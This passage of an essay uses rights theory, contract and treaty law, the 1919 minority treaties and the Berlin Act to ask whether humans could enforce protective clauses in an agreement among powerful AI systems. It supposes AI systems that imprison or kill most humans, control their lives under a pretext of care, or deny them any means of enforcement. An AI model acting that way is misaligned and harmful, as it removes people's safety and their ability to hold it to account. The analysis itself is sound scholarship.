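Hart argued against the view that having a right is simply benefiting from someone else's duty, because talk of rights would then add nothing to talk of duties. A class at Pomona College replied that rights may not have to add anything, and that in any case the son benefits from the promise too, since he wants his mother looked after. The second reply lets the benefit view explain the son's right, but the view still seems to give his mother a right as well, which Hart thought was a mistake.

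Under the will theory, the rights created by a protective clause would normally belong to the AI systems. If they all agreed to abandon the clause, that might be cruel, but it would not violate anyone's right under the agreement. Humans could still hold rights despite being weaker, because the theory only requires a right-holder to be able to make choices and to control the duty. Humans can make choices, so if the systems agreed that humans could enforce or waive the clause, humans would have a right in Hart's full sense. An AI system might refuse to give humans this control because it thinks their choices are too badly informed, just as parents do not let a toddler waive a vaccination.

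Humans may also have rights that do not come from any agreement. Hart argues that if there are any moral rights, there is at least one natural right, the equal right of all to be free. Under this right, others may not coerce or restrain any adult human capable of choice, with certain exceptions such as preventing coercion. If AI systems can have moral duties, they would violate this right by imprisoning people, whatever the systems had agreed. Humans would need a clause in the agreement mainly for things that nobody otherwise owes them, such as a share of the resources of space.

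### Children and the interest theory

The main rival of the will theory is the interest theory, which holds that rights protect people's interests rather than their choices. In Joseph Raz's version, a person has a right if some aspect of that person's well-being is a sufficient reason for others to have a duty. Neil MacCormick argued in a 1976 essay that a baby has a right to care, although it cannot demand care, waive it or forgive its absence. If rights were powers of choice, the baby would have none, so MacCormick rejected the will theory.

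Defenders of the will theory can answer that parents or guardians make the choices on the child's behalf. But a guardian may not release an abuser as a favour, the way a creditor can release a debtor. The guardian's powers exist to serve the child, so the child's interest seems to come first. The law also tends to favour the interest theory. If someone injures a child or a mentally disabled person, Western legal systems require compensation for the victim, which is easy to explain if the duty was owed to the victim. A child's right against abuse doesn't depend on a contract, and every other person has the matching duty.

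The interest theory may imply too many rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Legal Rights* describes an objection that grew out of Hart's example. One person makes a contract with another under which the other must pay $100 to a third. The third person's grandmother is glad to see her grandchild do well, so she also has an interest in the payment, but hardly anyone would conclude that she has a right to it.

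David Lyons proposed a narrower version of the theory in 1969, in which only someone the duty is meant to benefit can have a right. Matthew Kramer later added what he calls Bentham's test, under which people can have a right only if a breach would typically be bad for them. The grandmother seems to fail Lyons's condition, because the contract is meant to get money to her grandchild, not to please her. The elderly mother in Hart's example meets both conditions, since the promise is for her sake and neglect would typically harm her. On these versions of the theory, she can have a right alongside her son's.

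The case of children shows that someone can have a right without controlling it, but it gives less support to the mother's claim. A baby has a right to care from its parents even if nobody has promised anything. The mother has no claim on the carer's time until he makes the promise, so the promise has to create her right, and he made it to her son. A defender of Hart can say that the carer's duty rests on the son's interest in relying on people's word. The best reply is that the duty can also rest on the mother's interest in being cared for. If the carer takes the favour and leaves her without food, it seems odd to say that he should apologise only to her son.

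Whether humans have a right under a protective clause then depends largely on what the clause is for. If an AI system cares about humans and obtains a promise for their sake, then under the interest theory humans have a right to what the others promised. If two systems stay off Earth only because each fears that the other will seize its factories, the duty serves the systems, and humans, like the grandmother, only benefit from it. A general rule of property is different. Legislators may protect property to raise more tax revenue, but each owner still has a right against thieves. If AI systems adopted such a rule out of fear of one another and counted humans as owners, humans would have rights under it even though no system had wanted to help them.

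Rules can also protect people without giving them legal rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Hart took this view of criminal law, which may protect people's moral rights but does not give them legal ones. In most countries, for example, the victim of an assault cannot cancel the prosecution. If AI systems jointly enforced a ban on killing humans, Hart would presumably have said that the ban protected humans without giving them legal rights. Humans might be very safe, but their safety would depend entirely on the AI systems that enforced the ban.

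### When a contract gives an outsider a right

Courts have to settle this dispute because an outsider who sues must either win or lose. The classic American case is *Lawrence v Fox*, which the Court of Appeals of New York decided in 1859. Holly owed Lawrence $300 and lent the same amount to Fox, who promised Holly that he would pay it to Lawrence the next day. Fox did not pay. When Lawrence sued, Fox objected that he had never promised Lawrence anything.

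Lawrence won. Judge Gray, who wrote the main opinion, relied on New York decisions going back to 1806. He compared Fox to a trustee, who must pay the beneficiary of a trust even though someone else set up the trust. Gray added that courts should not apply technical rules more strictly to reach a different result "in the face of manifest justice". The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Lawrence v. Fox, 1859* calls the decision the foundation of the modern law of third-party beneficiaries.

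Two of the six judges in the majority gave another reason, that Holly was Lawrence's agent and Lawrence could approve his action once he heard about it. This would make Lawrence a party to the contract. Humans could use the same argument if one of the AI systems had negotiated for them, as the loyal systems do in *AI 2027*, but not if every system was acting only for itself.

Judge Comstock wrote in dissent that Lawrence "had nothing to do with the promise". Holly had supplied the money and could at any time have asked for it back or told Fox to pay a different creditor, so Comstock did not see how Lawrence could have a right to it. This argument is close to the will theory, which came a century later. Gray answered that Lawrence had not released Fox, and he doubted that Holly could have done so without Lawrence. The judges therefore disagreed about who controlled the promise as well as who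 could sue on it.

English judges had moved towards Comstock's position. In the seventeenth century, stressing the tie between father and child, they let a daughter enforce a promise to pay her £1,000. Her father had obtained the promise by agreeing not to cut down timber. But in *Price v Easton*, a later case that Comstock cites, a worker left his wages with his employer, who promised to use them to pay the worker's debt of £13. The employer kept the money, and the creditor lost in court because he was a stranger to the contract. Until 1999 an outsider generally had no right to sue, even if the whole purpose of the contract was to benefit that person, according to the explanatory notes to the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*.

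The older rule followed from the idea that people can sue on a promise only if they received it and gave something in return. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, critics complained that the rule created a legal "black hole". Suppose the old rule applies and Adam evicts Clara. Clara cannot sue for her loss, and Bruno, who can sue, is unlikely to get more than token damages because he has lost no money. Adam would then pay almost nothing for breaking his promise. A protective clause could have the same defect if only AI systems could complain and compensation were based on their losses.

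American law now separates intended beneficiaries, who can enforce a promise, from incidental ones, who cannot. The usual test is section 302 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. Prince (1984), in *Perfecting the Third Party Beneficiary Standing Rule Under Section 302*, gives its text. An outsider is an intended beneficiary only if

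1. the parties have not agreed otherwise;
2. recognising a right in the outsider is an appropriate way to carry out the parties' intention; and
3. either the promise will pay off money that the promisee owes the outsider, or the circumstances show that the promisee intends to give the outsider the benefit.

Everyone else who gains is an incidental beneficiary. If a homeowner hires a builder to put up an expensive house, the neighbour's land may rise in value, but the neighbour can't sue if the builder abandons the job. Lawrence meets the third condition because Fox's payment would have cleared Holly's debt. Clara meets it because Bruno wanted her to have the room. Adam's lack of interest in her doesn't matter, because the condition concerns only the promisee. This would help humans if an AI system that cared about them obtained a promise from one that didn't.

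The second condition is harder to meet. Prince describes a case in which a relief agency received an American government grant to resettle refugees from Vietnam, and some of the refugees sued, claiming it had run the programme badly. The programme was clearly for refugees, but they lost because the agency had not accepted liability to them and the court found no evidence that the agreement was intended to give individual refugees rights. In an Oregon case, parents gave up their child in return for the state's promise to find him an adoptive home. He ended up in foster care and sued, and the state's supreme court left open the possibility that he was an intended beneficiary. Prince finds that courts have applied the requirement of intent inconsistently, which makes such cases hard to predict.

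The UK's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. An outsider can also enforce a term that "purports to confer a benefit" on them, unless the contract, properly read, shows that the parties did not want them to be able to enforce it. Once a term purports to benefit an identified outsider, a promisor who denies the right has to find something in the contract against it. The Vietnamese refugees might have done better under this rule.

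The Act also requires the contract to identify the outsider expressly, by name, by description or as a member of a class, but the outsider need not exist yet. The explanatory notes mention an unborn child, a future spouse and a company not yet registered. If a clause were meant to last for centuries, most of the people it protects would be born after the agreement. Under a similar rule, the word "humans" could cover them all.

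A right of this kind depends on the contract that creates it. The parties may attach conditions, such as a duty to arbitrate instead of going to court. The promisor can also use many of the same defences against the outsider that would have worked against the promisee. If Bruno tricked Adam into signing, Adam may be able to use that as a defence against Clara, even though she knew nothing about the trick. If an AI settlement followed this model, one system might excuse itself from its promise about humans because another system had deceived it. To avoid this, the systems could agree in advance that humans' rights would not depend on how the systems behaved towards each other. The UK Act lets parties exclude such defences.

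Neither test settles the philosophers' dispute, but each draws on both sides. The outsider gets the power to sue, which is the sort of control Hart required, and gets it because the parties meant to benefit the outsider, as Lyons's version of the interest theory would suggest. The parties can still benefit an outsider without granting the right.

### When a treaty gives individuals a right

Treaties are a closer comparison than domestic contracts, because powerful AI systems would not be subject to the contract law of New York or England, and states similarly have no legislature above them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations 1980) contains the basic rules for third states, meaning states that are not parties to a treaty. Under article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 adds that a third state takes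 on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Article 36 sets a looser requirement for rights. The parties must intend to give the right to the state, to a group of states that includes it, or to all states, and the state must assent, but the Convention presumes assent until the state indicates otherwise.

By analogy, AI systems could give humans rights without asking them, but could not order humans to disarm or to leave a continent unless humans agreed in writing. The requirement of written agreement would help protect humans, since a clause that reserves Earth for them might also confine them to it. But the Convention's articles on outsiders cover only states, so a human population could not rely on those articles if the AI systems did not recognise it as anything like a state.

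Individuals had some success in an earlier case, the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig* (1928). After the First World War, Danzig, now Gdańsk, became a Free City, and Poland took over most of its railways. In October 1921, Danzig and Poland signed an agreement about the railway officials who passed into Polish service. The two governments later disagreed about whether these officials could sue the Polish railways in Danzig's courts for money due under the agreement. The League of Nations' High Commissioner in Danzig decided that they could sue over their contracts of service but not under the agreement itself. Danzig appealed to the Council of the League, which asked the Court for its opinion.

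Poland argued that a treaty creates rights and duties only between the governments that sign it, so if Poland had broken the agreement, it was answerable to Danzig, not to the officials. Danzig replied that the substance of the agreement mattered more than its form, and that the two governments had meant it to be part of the officials' terms of employment.

The Court accepted Poland's starting point that a treaty does not, as such, create direct rights for individuals. But the purpose of a treaty can be to adopt "definite rules creating individual rights and obligations" that national courts can enforce. Whether this agreement did so depended on what the two governments intended, which the Court looked for in the text and in how they had carried it out. Several articles dealt with matters that could lead to claims for money. Another let Poland adopt its own disciplinary law but required the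 agreement to be amended to match, which would have been unnecessary if Polish law alone had governed the officials. The two sides had also signed a memorandum that put the agreement fully into effect on the day Poland took over the railways. The Court concluded that the officials could sue.

Each official had also signed a declaration accepting the conditions in the agreement. Danzig thought this signature made the conditions binding between the official and the railways, which would have brought the officials close to being parties. The Court saw no need to examine the declarations at length. It based the right to sue on what Poland and Danzig had intended, so it did not need the officials' consent.

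The Danzig opinion is the best precedent for humans because it shows that outsiders can gain enforceable rights from an agreement between powers. But its conditions are demanding: the rules must be definite, the parties must intend them to create individual rights, and a court must be available. Danzig had functioning courts and a government willing to take up the officials' case. An agreement among AI systems would have to provide its own equivalents of those courts and that government.

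### Three sample clauses

Suppose two AI systems are considering three ways to protect humans, each of which would stand alone in their agreement:

- The entry clause: "Neither system shall enter Earth."
- The reserve clause: "Earth is reserved for its human inhabitants."
- The payment clause: "Each system shall pay humans a fixed share."

The legal tests would not bind the systems, but they show what a careful reader could infer from each wording. The table gives the likely results if the rest of the agreement does not mention humans.

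| Clause | Mention of humans | Section 302 | UK Act of 1999 | Danzig opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | None | Incidental beneficiaries, unless the circumstances show that a system wanted the promise for their sake | No right | No right |
| Reserve | As a class | Probably intended beneficiaries | Right to enforce | Doubtful, because the rule is vague |
| Payment | As a class | Intended beneficiaries if the payment is for their sake | Right to enforce | Right to enforce, if a court exists and the share is definite |

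Whether the entry clause gives humans a right or only a benefit depends on why the systems agreed to it. If each wanted to keep the other away from Earth's mines and chip factories, humans are incidental beneficiaries, like the neighbour whose land rises in value. But a system that loved humans might propose the same words because it thought humans would do best alone. Section 302 allows a court to consider such circumstances. The UK Act does not, because the contract never identifies humans. A short preamble would change this, for example "So that humans may live undisturbed, neither system shall enter Earth."

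The entry clause would also protect humans poorly. A system could block the sunlight from orbit without breaking its promise. If people in a city wanted a system to come and stop an epidemic, they could not waive the ban, because the systems made that promise to each other. On the will theory, the people's inability to waive it is a clear sign that the right belongs to the systems.

The reserve clause identifies humans, and the word "for" suggests that it is meant to benefit them. Under the UK Act this probably creates a right, unless something else in the agreement indicates otherwise. But a government can reserve a forest for wolves without giving the wolves any right to it, and two AI systems might think of Earth in the same way. Section 302 would require some evidence that the systems wanted humans to hold a right and not just to live there. The Danzig test is harder to meet because the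 clause does not state what either system must do or avoid, so it is unclear whether mining the Moon, for example, would breach it.

Humans have the clearest claim under the payment clause, because the systems perform their promise by giving something to humans. This clause resembles Fox's promise to pay Lawrence and the articles about money in the Danzig agreement. But a payment is not always meant to benefit its recipient. Suppose the two systems only want to slow each other's growth, so they agree that each must give 1% of its resources to humans. If they would be just as content to destroy those resources, neither intends to benefit humans. Section 302 would then count against humans, because it depends on what the promisee intended. The UK Act would probably still support their claim, because the term purports to benefit a class it names, whatever the motive.

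The payment clause gives humans a clear right to payment, but it does not forbid either system to kill them. The systems could kill all but a thousand people, pay the survivors the full share, and still keep their promise. The reserve clause is vaguer, but it would at least give humans an argument against being killed. To protect humans well, the systems would have to combine the two clauses and state who may enforce them: "Earth and a fixed share of all other resources belong to humans, living and future, who may enforce this promise against either system."

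The right to enforce the agreement may be the hardest part to obtain. Section 302 and the UK Act both let the parties rule out any right for outsiders, and one line doing so would defeat humans' claim under all three sample clauses. An AI system that doesn't care about humans might agree to stay away from Earth but refuse to give humans any right to enforce that promise. A system that does care would have to bargain separately for the protection and for humans' right to enforce it.

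## The minority treaties of 1919 and how far they resemble an AI agreement

After the First World War, new borders left millions of people in states where most others spoke a different language or practised a different religion, such as Germans in Poland and Hungarians in Romania. In what are now called the minority treaties, the victorious powers made these states promise to treat their minorities fairly. The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, undertook to see that they kept their promises. The minorities were third-party beneficiaries of these treaties, as humans would be of an agreement among AI systems. But the AI systems would be strong, unlike most of the states that made the promises. A colonial treaty of 1885 is closer to an AI agreement in that respect, and it turned out much worse than the minority treaties.

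### What Poland promised

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and Poland signed the *Treaty between the Principal Allied and Associated Powers and Poland* at Versailles on 28 June 1919, the same day as the peace treaty with Germany. It became the model for the other minority treaties. Nobody signed for the Germans, Jews, Ukrainians and other minorities who would live in the new state. President Wilson sent the treaty to the US Senate that August, but the Senate never considered it, so the United States never ratified it.

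Poland's main promises were these:

- **Article 1:** Articles 2 to 8 would be fundamental law, which no other Polish law or official action could override.
- **Article 2:** All inhabitants would have full protection of life and liberty and could practise their religion freely.
- **Article 7:** All Polish nationals would have the same civil and political rights, including access to public jobs and the professions. They could use any language in private, in business, in print and at public meetings, and would have adequate facilities to use their own language in court.
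- **Article 8:** Minorities could run their own schools, charities and religious institutions at their own expense.
- **Article 9:** Where a minority made up a considerable proportion of a town or district, public primary schools would teach its children in their own language. The minority would also get a fair share of public money for education, religion and charity.

Articles 8 and 9 went beyond equal treatment, which a government could satisfy by teaching all children in Polish. Articles 10 and 11 gave Jews further protection. Local Jewish committees would distribute the public money for Jewish schools, and nobody could force Jews to break their Sabbath by appearing in court.

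Most of these rights belonged to "Polish nationals", so Poland could have avoided its obligations by refusing people citizenship. Articles 3 to 6 prevented this by automatically making Polish nationals of most residents of the transferred territories, along with anyone born in Poland without another nationality. Romania had to make a similar promise to Jews living there who had no other nationality, according to the United Nations' *The International Protection of Minorities Under the League of Nations* (1947). An agreement that protected "humans" would need a comparable rule, because otherwise an AI system could reduce its obligations by deciding that people with brain implants, for example, no longer counted as human.

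### Why the great powers wanted the promises

Four days before the signing, the French premier Georges Clemenceau, who presided over the peace conference, explained the treaty to the Polish prime minister, Ignacy Paderewski, in his *Letter Addressed to M. Paderewski by the President of the Conference* (1919). The letter begins by pointing out that when the great powers recognised a new state or gave an existing one much more territory, it had long been their custom to require that state to accept certain principles of government. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, for instance, Bismarck had accepted Serbia's independence on condition that Serbia grant religious liberty.

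Clemenceau also argued that the Allied powers were responsible for the peoples they were placing under Polish rule. Poland owed its independence to the Allies' efforts and sacrifices, so they had to secure protection for these peoples that would outlast changes in Poland's constitution. Finally, he argued that guarantees would help keep the peace. The populations had been enemies for years, and he thought minorities would accept their new state more easily if they had guarantees from the start. He hoped that knowing about the guarantees would do much to make enforcement unnecessary.

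AI systems would accept the argument from responsibility only if they felt answerable for people whose lives their settlement had disrupted, but even systems that do not care about humans could accept the argument from peace. Suppose that system A cares about people who live on land controlled by system B, and might go to war with B if B mistreated them. Both systems then have a reason to agree in advance on how B will treat these people, even though only A cares what happens to them.

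Poland was weak, but as a party to the treaty it could still influence the wording. Paderewski sent objections on 16 June, and the powers changed the text. In the final version, German speakers could claim the benefits of article 9 only in territory that Poland had gained from Germany. Elsewhere in Poland, Clemenceau wrote, they would depend on the generosity of the Polish government, just as Polish speakers in Germany depended on the German one. Any beneficiary faces this risk, because the party that has to keep a promise can negotiate to weaken it before signing.

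### Who owed what to whom

By the United Nations count, seventeen states or territories accepted obligations of this kind. They did so in several ways.

| Source of the obligation | States and territories |
|---|---|
| Treaties with new or enlarged states on the winning side | Czechoslovakia, Greece, Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia |
| Peace treaties with defeated states | Austria, Bulgaria, Hungary, Turkey |
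| Declarations to the League's Council | Albania, Estonia, Finland (for the Åland Islands), Iraq, Latvia, Lithuania |
| Separate conventions with Poland | Danzig, Germany (for part of Upper Silesia) |

Germany was the only great power among them, and its obligation covered one part of one region for fifteen years.

According to the United Nations study, a state that signed a treaty owed its obligations to the other parties, while a state that made a declaration owed them to the League. Poland was thus the promisor and the great powers were the promisees. The minorities benefited from these obligations, but this gave them no legal claim against the state. They could petition the League, but a petition only supplied information and did not oblige the Council to act.

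The minorities were in the same position as the elderly mother in Hart's example. The study still freely uses the term "rights" for minorities, as the interest theory would allow. But the lack of a legal claim was a serious weakness for a Jewish family whose local school had lost its funding.

Article 1 required Poland to recognise articles 2 to 8 as fundamental law. If Polish courts applied them as such, members of a minority could rely on them there, much as Danzig's railway officials could sue under the agreement between Danzig and Poland. But these courts belonged to the state that had made the promise, and article 9, on public schooling, was not among the fundamental laws. AI systems could copy article 1 by building the clause protecting humans into the rules that govern their conduct, but humans would then depend on each system to apply those rules against itself.

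### Weak promisors and strong guarantors

The great powers had leverage over Poland. Clemenceau reminded Paderewski that Poland would depend largely on their resources, through the League, to keep its new territories. Most of the other states were also small or medium-sized, and many owed the powers their existence or much of their land. In an AI agreement, the strongest systems would be restraining themselves, and they would have no stronger power to depend on.

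The great powers of 1919 were unwilling to restrain themselves in this way. Latvia proposed in 1922 that the League study general rules for protecting minorities in all its member states. Lithuania asked for a general convention in 1925, and Poland did so repeatedly in the 1930s. The bound states argued that if the system was good, it should apply to every state. States outside it replied that the treaties dealt with special circumstances, and that extending them to countries that had no such minorities, or had already reached a successful settlement, would create an artificial problem. The League rejected every proposal to extend the system. In 1922 its Assembly expressed only the hope that the other states would treat their own minorities at least as well as the treaties required. In 1933 Haiti's delegate suggested a convention on the rights of all people, but nothing came of it.

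This unequal treatment weakened the treaty system. In 1934, Poland announced that it would stop cooperating with the League's supervision until the same rules applied to all states. AI systems that accepted equal obligations would avoid this grievance, but the history suggests that the strongest system might refuse them.

The United Nations study finds that minorities nowhere suffered a regime of persecution and that states on the whole respected their rights. This seems generous, since several governments continued to abuse minorities and the League often failed to act on complaints. The study attributes the results mainly to political conditions rather than the League's procedures. For example, Czechoslovakia had a liberal democracy in which German parties took part in the government until April 1938, and the wartime Allies used their influence in favour of minorities. An agreement among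 AI systems could copy the text of the treaties without reproducing either condition.

A settlement among very unequal AI systems might look more like the 1919 treaties. The strongest system could require weaker ones to protect the humans on their territory, in return for recognising their borders, and accept no such duty itself. Humans under the weaker systems would then have a powerful guarantor, while those under the strongest would depend on its generosity, as Polish speakers in most of Germany depended on the German government's.

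### The colonial powers' promise at Berlin

In November 1884, representatives of fourteen states, most of them European, met in Berlin to agree on trade in the Congo basin and on rules for claiming African coasts. They wanted to avoid fighting each other over Africa. They never consulted any African representatives, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference*.

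The resulting treaty, the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* of February 1885, nevertheless contained a protective clause. In article 6, the powers ruling or exercising influence in the Congo basin bound themselves "to watch over the preservation of the native tribes". They also promised to improve Africans' moral and material well-being, to help suppress slavery and to guarantee freedom of religion. This is much closer to an AI agreement than the Polish treaty is, because strong parties made promises to one another about people who had no part in the negotiations, and did so mainly to keep the peace among themselves.

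The powers provided little means of enforcing the Act. An international commission was to supervise its principles only in areas that no power ruled. In a serious dispute, the signatories had to try mediation before going to war, but arbitration was optional. A foreign trader wronged by one of the commission's officials could complain through his country's consul, but Africans mistreated by a colonial government had no comparable procedure.

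The test came in the Congo Free State, which the powers had recognised as the private property of King Leopold II of Belgium. As its rubber exports grew, reports spread that soldiers were forcing villagers to collect fixed amounts of forest produce. According to Hansard (1903), the record of parliamentary debates, a British minister told Parliament in March 1903 that the government had no plans to approach the other signatories. The House of Commons passed a resolution on the subject in May, and by late June ministers were drafting a message to the signatories (Hansard, 1903).

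In August 1903, the British foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, asked the signatories of the Berlin Act whether the Congo State had kept its pledge under article 6, and proposed that the powers confer (Lansdowne 1903, *Dispatch of Lord Lansdowne to the signatories of the Berlin Act*). He admitted that he did not know how far the accusations were true, though the Congo's own courts had convicted white officials of outrages against Africans. He also complained that the state's claim to nearly all the land and its produce shut out foreign traders, contrary to the Act's rules on free trade. Britain, a promisee, invoked the promise only eighteen years after it was made, under pressure from its own parliament and with a commercial interest in the outcome.

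In its reply, printed in Casement's *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (1904), the Congo State denied any systematic cruelty and accused Britain of using humanitarian concern as a pretext. It argued that the Act gave no signatory a right to intervene in another's internal administration. It said the labour was a tax that took no more than forty hours a month, and defended the tax by quoting a British minister, Joseph Chamberlain, who had told the Commons that Africans had to be taught to work in their own interest. A duty to improve people's "moral and material well-being" is so vague that a promisor can claim to fulfil it through forced labour. An AI system with a similar duty to care for humans might claim to be fulfilling it while controlling every part of their lives.

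Belgium took over the Congo in 1908. In notes that accompany *Ambassador Reid to the Secretary of State* (Reid, 1909), a report from the American ambassador in London, the British government wrote that forced labour under Leopold had taken nearly all of an adult's time in large districts, year after year. It added that disease and the system of administration had emptied some districts. Britain called the continuing system "indistinguishable from slavery" and refused to recognise the annexation until the abuses stopped. Belgium answered that it would examine a request for arbitration with good will, but would not accept compulsory arbitration when the Berlin Act left it optional for everyone else. Britain's strongest means of pressure, withholding recognition, did not come from the Act.

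*Between law and history* (Craven, 2015) reports that several historians considered the Act largely empty. One of them, Sybil Crowe, noted that the Congo basin later saw some of the worst brutality in colonial history. Craven argues that the Act did have an effect, though a perverse one, because colonial rule resulted from the free-trade regime that was supposed to prevent it. If he is right, an agreement can harm the people it promises to protect by giving the parties reasons to govern them.

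Article 6 of the Berlin Act gave Britain agreed wording to cite when accusing another power, and the public campaign would have been weaker without it. But this is only one case, and Leopold's administration profited from breaking the promise. AI systems that had no use for human labour would lack that motive, but they might want the land. The Berlin Act shows that a vague promise among powerful parties is worth little when one of them gains by breaking it and the others will not sacrifice much to stop it.

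### What minorities had that humans would lack

Even the minorities of 1919 had advantages that humans without bargaining power would lack. Article 7 gave them equal political rights, so they could elect representatives, and in Czechoslovakia their parties could join a governing coalition. Humans under an AI agreement could hold their own elections, but these would give them no say over the AI systems unless the agreement provided for it.

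Minorities also farmed, traded and paid taxes, and they could serve in the army, so a government that ruined them would lose some revenue and soldiers. But a state's need for people's work protects them only if they can refuse to do it or take it elsewhere. In the Congo, the state badly needed African labour but used force to obtain it, so the need gave workers little bargaining power.

Some minorities had a kin state, a neighbouring country whose majority shared their language or nationality and might take up their case. Germans in Poland had Germany, but Jews had no such state. In an agreement among AI systems, the nearest equivalent to a kin state would be an AI system that cared about humans.

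Finally, many members of minorities could leave or assimilate. Under article 3 of the Polish treaty, adults entitled to another nationality could choose it and move to that country within twelve months. They could keep their land in Poland and take their belongings without export duties. Others could learn Polish and raise their children as Poles, although the treaties were meant partly to make this unnecessary. Humans could not join the population of AI systems so easily, and they would have no independent country to move to if those systems had divided up all the habitable territory.

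## Who could invoke the agreement

Suppose that Adam changes the locks and Clara wants her room back. She can *complain* if some person or body will accept her letter. She can *start a proceeding* if that body must then examine and decide her case. She can *obtain a remedy* if the decision gets her the room, or money in its place, even without Adam's consent. Lawrence could do all three against Fox, because a New York court had to hear his case and could make Fox pay, while most of the minorities protected by the 1919 treaties could only complain.

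Someone who can only complain cannot invoke an agreement, because nobody has to act on the complaint. Complaining can still help, since Bruno might read Clara's letter and take Adam to court, but only if he believes her and thinks her room is worth a quarrel with his brother.

### How a petition moved through the League

Article 12 of the *Treaty between the Principal Allied and Associated Powers and Poland* let any member of the League's Council bring a breach, or the danger of one, to the Council's attention. The Council, a small body on which the great powers had permanent seats, could then take whatever action it thought proper. The minorities had no such right. Their petitions only gave the Council information. The United Nations study traces this rule to the Tittoni report, which the Council adopted in October 1920.

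On the same day, Arthur Balfour, speaking for Britain, pointed out that to protect a minority, some member would have to take on "the duty of accusing a State", and that few governments would want to do so. The Council therefore developed a procedure that began with a petition and had a committee, instead of a single government, make the accusation.

One person could send a petition, and so could a group or a government without a seat on the Council. The League's Secretary-General first decided whether the petition was *receivable*, meaning fit for examination. A Council resolution of September 1923 set five conditions:

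1. The petition had to concern the protection of minorities under the treaties.
2. It could not ask to end the political ties between the minority and its state.
3. It could not come from an anonymous or unreliable source.
4. It could not use violent language.
5. It had to contain something that no recent petition had already raised.

Petitioners who failed a condition could correct the fault and try again. The third condition was harsher than it looks, because the Secretary-General sent every receivable petition to the accused government. For example, a farmer who complained about the police had to sign a document that the government in charge of those police would read.

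The accused government had three weeks to decide whether to comment and two months to send its comments, and the Council's president could give it longer. The government could also argue that the petition was not receivable after all. Governments succeeded with this argument against two petitions from 1932 to 1934.

The petition and the comments then went to a committee made up of the Council's president and two other members whom the president chose. A 1925 rule excluded the accused state, its neighbours, and any state whose majority belonged to the same people as the minority. This made the committees more impartial, but it also kept out the governments that cared most about the petitioners. A similar rule in an AI agreement might exclude, for being biased, the one system that favoured protecting humans.

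The committees met in private. Government representatives sometimes explained their case in person, but no committee ever let a petitioner speak or visited the place in question. In 1921 Gilbert Murray, a delegate for South Africa, had proposed inquiries on the spot, but the League rejected this. The committee members were politicians, and besides the law they considered how important the matter was, how tolerant the government had been and how loyally the minority had behaved. A family could therefore lose its case partly because of what its neighbours had done.

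In most cases the committee did not know enough either to refer the matter to the Council or to drop it. It then approached the government informally and tried to get concessions for the petitioners, which could take a single session or several years. The argument for this method was that a government might concede in private what it would refuse under public pressure. But petitioners did not hear what was said, so they could not correct false statements. If a committee dropped a case, it explained its reasons in a letter to the other Council members. From 1929, the League encouraged committees to publish their results, but only if the government agreed.

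Any Council member could still take up a case that a committee had dropped. According to the United Nations study, members did not use this right, and none ever opened a case in the Council without a petition. Poland objected that the committees had taken over a right that belonged to individual members. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the objection in 1923 because a committee's three members were also Council members.

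If a case did reach the Council, the meetings and documents were public, so petitioners could finally follow what was happening. They still could not speak, because the Council did not regard them as parties. The accused state joined the Council for the case and had a vote, and since the Council decided unanimously, it could pass a resolution only if that state agreed. The Council could criticise a government in public but could not order it to reopen a school. One Council member, the rapporteur, usually looked for a settlement that the accused state would accept. If the state later broke the settlement, the petitioner could send another petition.

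Article 12 let a Council member get around the accused state's vote by taking a dispute with Poland to the Permanent Court, whose judgment would bind Poland without its consent. Minorities could not do this, because only states could appear before the Court. Germany was the only government that used the power. It brought three cases, all about Germans in Poland, but withdrew two and received judgment in the third. The Council also asked the Court for five advisory opinions on minorities. Three concerned Germans in Poland, one Poles in Danzig and one Greeks in Albania. All eight matters therefore involved a minority with a kin state, and none was about the Jews.

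### What happened to 585 petitions

The League published statistics on petitions from June 1929. Each year in the table runs from June to May, and the last column includes petitions that had arrived in earlier years.

| Year | Received | Not receivable | Receivable | Concluded by a committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 57 | 26 | 31 | 29 |
| 1930–31 | 204 | 131 | 73 | 32 |
| 1931–32 | 101 | 21 | 80 | 48 |
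| 1932–33 | 57 | 20 | 37 | 37 |
| 1933–34 | 68 | 18 | 50 | 46 |
| 1934–35 | 46 | 9 | 35 | 37 |
| 1935–36 | 19 | 6 | 13 | 51 |
| 1936–37 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 1937–38 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 1938–39 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 585 | 245 | 338 | 298 |

The League turned away 42% of the petitions at the first step. More than half of these rejections came in 1930–31, and in the other nine years the rate was about 30%. Some of the rejected petitions only repeated others, so the League did not necessarily ignore two grievances in five. (Petitioners seem to have withdrawn the two petitions missing from the middle columns.)

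The committees met 740 times in the ten years, or about two and a half times for each petition they concluded. They fell behind between June 1930 and May 1932, when petitions were most numerous. In that period they received 153 receivable petitions and concluded 80. Concluded petitions include cases that a committee dropped, so not all of them were successful.

The statistics do not include the number of petitions that reached the Council, which would best show how often a complaint led to a public proceeding. A League report from 1929 says only that committees sent far fewer questions to the Council than they took up in informal negotiations.

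Petitions fell from 204 in 1930–31 to 4 in 1938–39. It seems likely that minorities stopped expecting an answer, especially after Poland refused in 1934 to cooperate any further. It is hard to believe that they had less to complain about in the Europe of 1938. An AI system that cited a lack of human complaints as proof of good treatment would need to show that humans still thought it worth complaining.

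### Upper Silesia and Franz Bernheim

The minorities of Upper Silesia had better access to the Council. Germany and Poland had divided the region between them, and in May 1922 they signed a convention that protected minorities on both sides of the new border for fifteen years. Each side had a minority office that accepted petitions, and a complaint could go from there to the president of a Mixed Commission for the whole region. Members of these minorities, unlike those of any other, could also start a proceeding by petitioning the Council directly, without waiting for a committee to take up their case.

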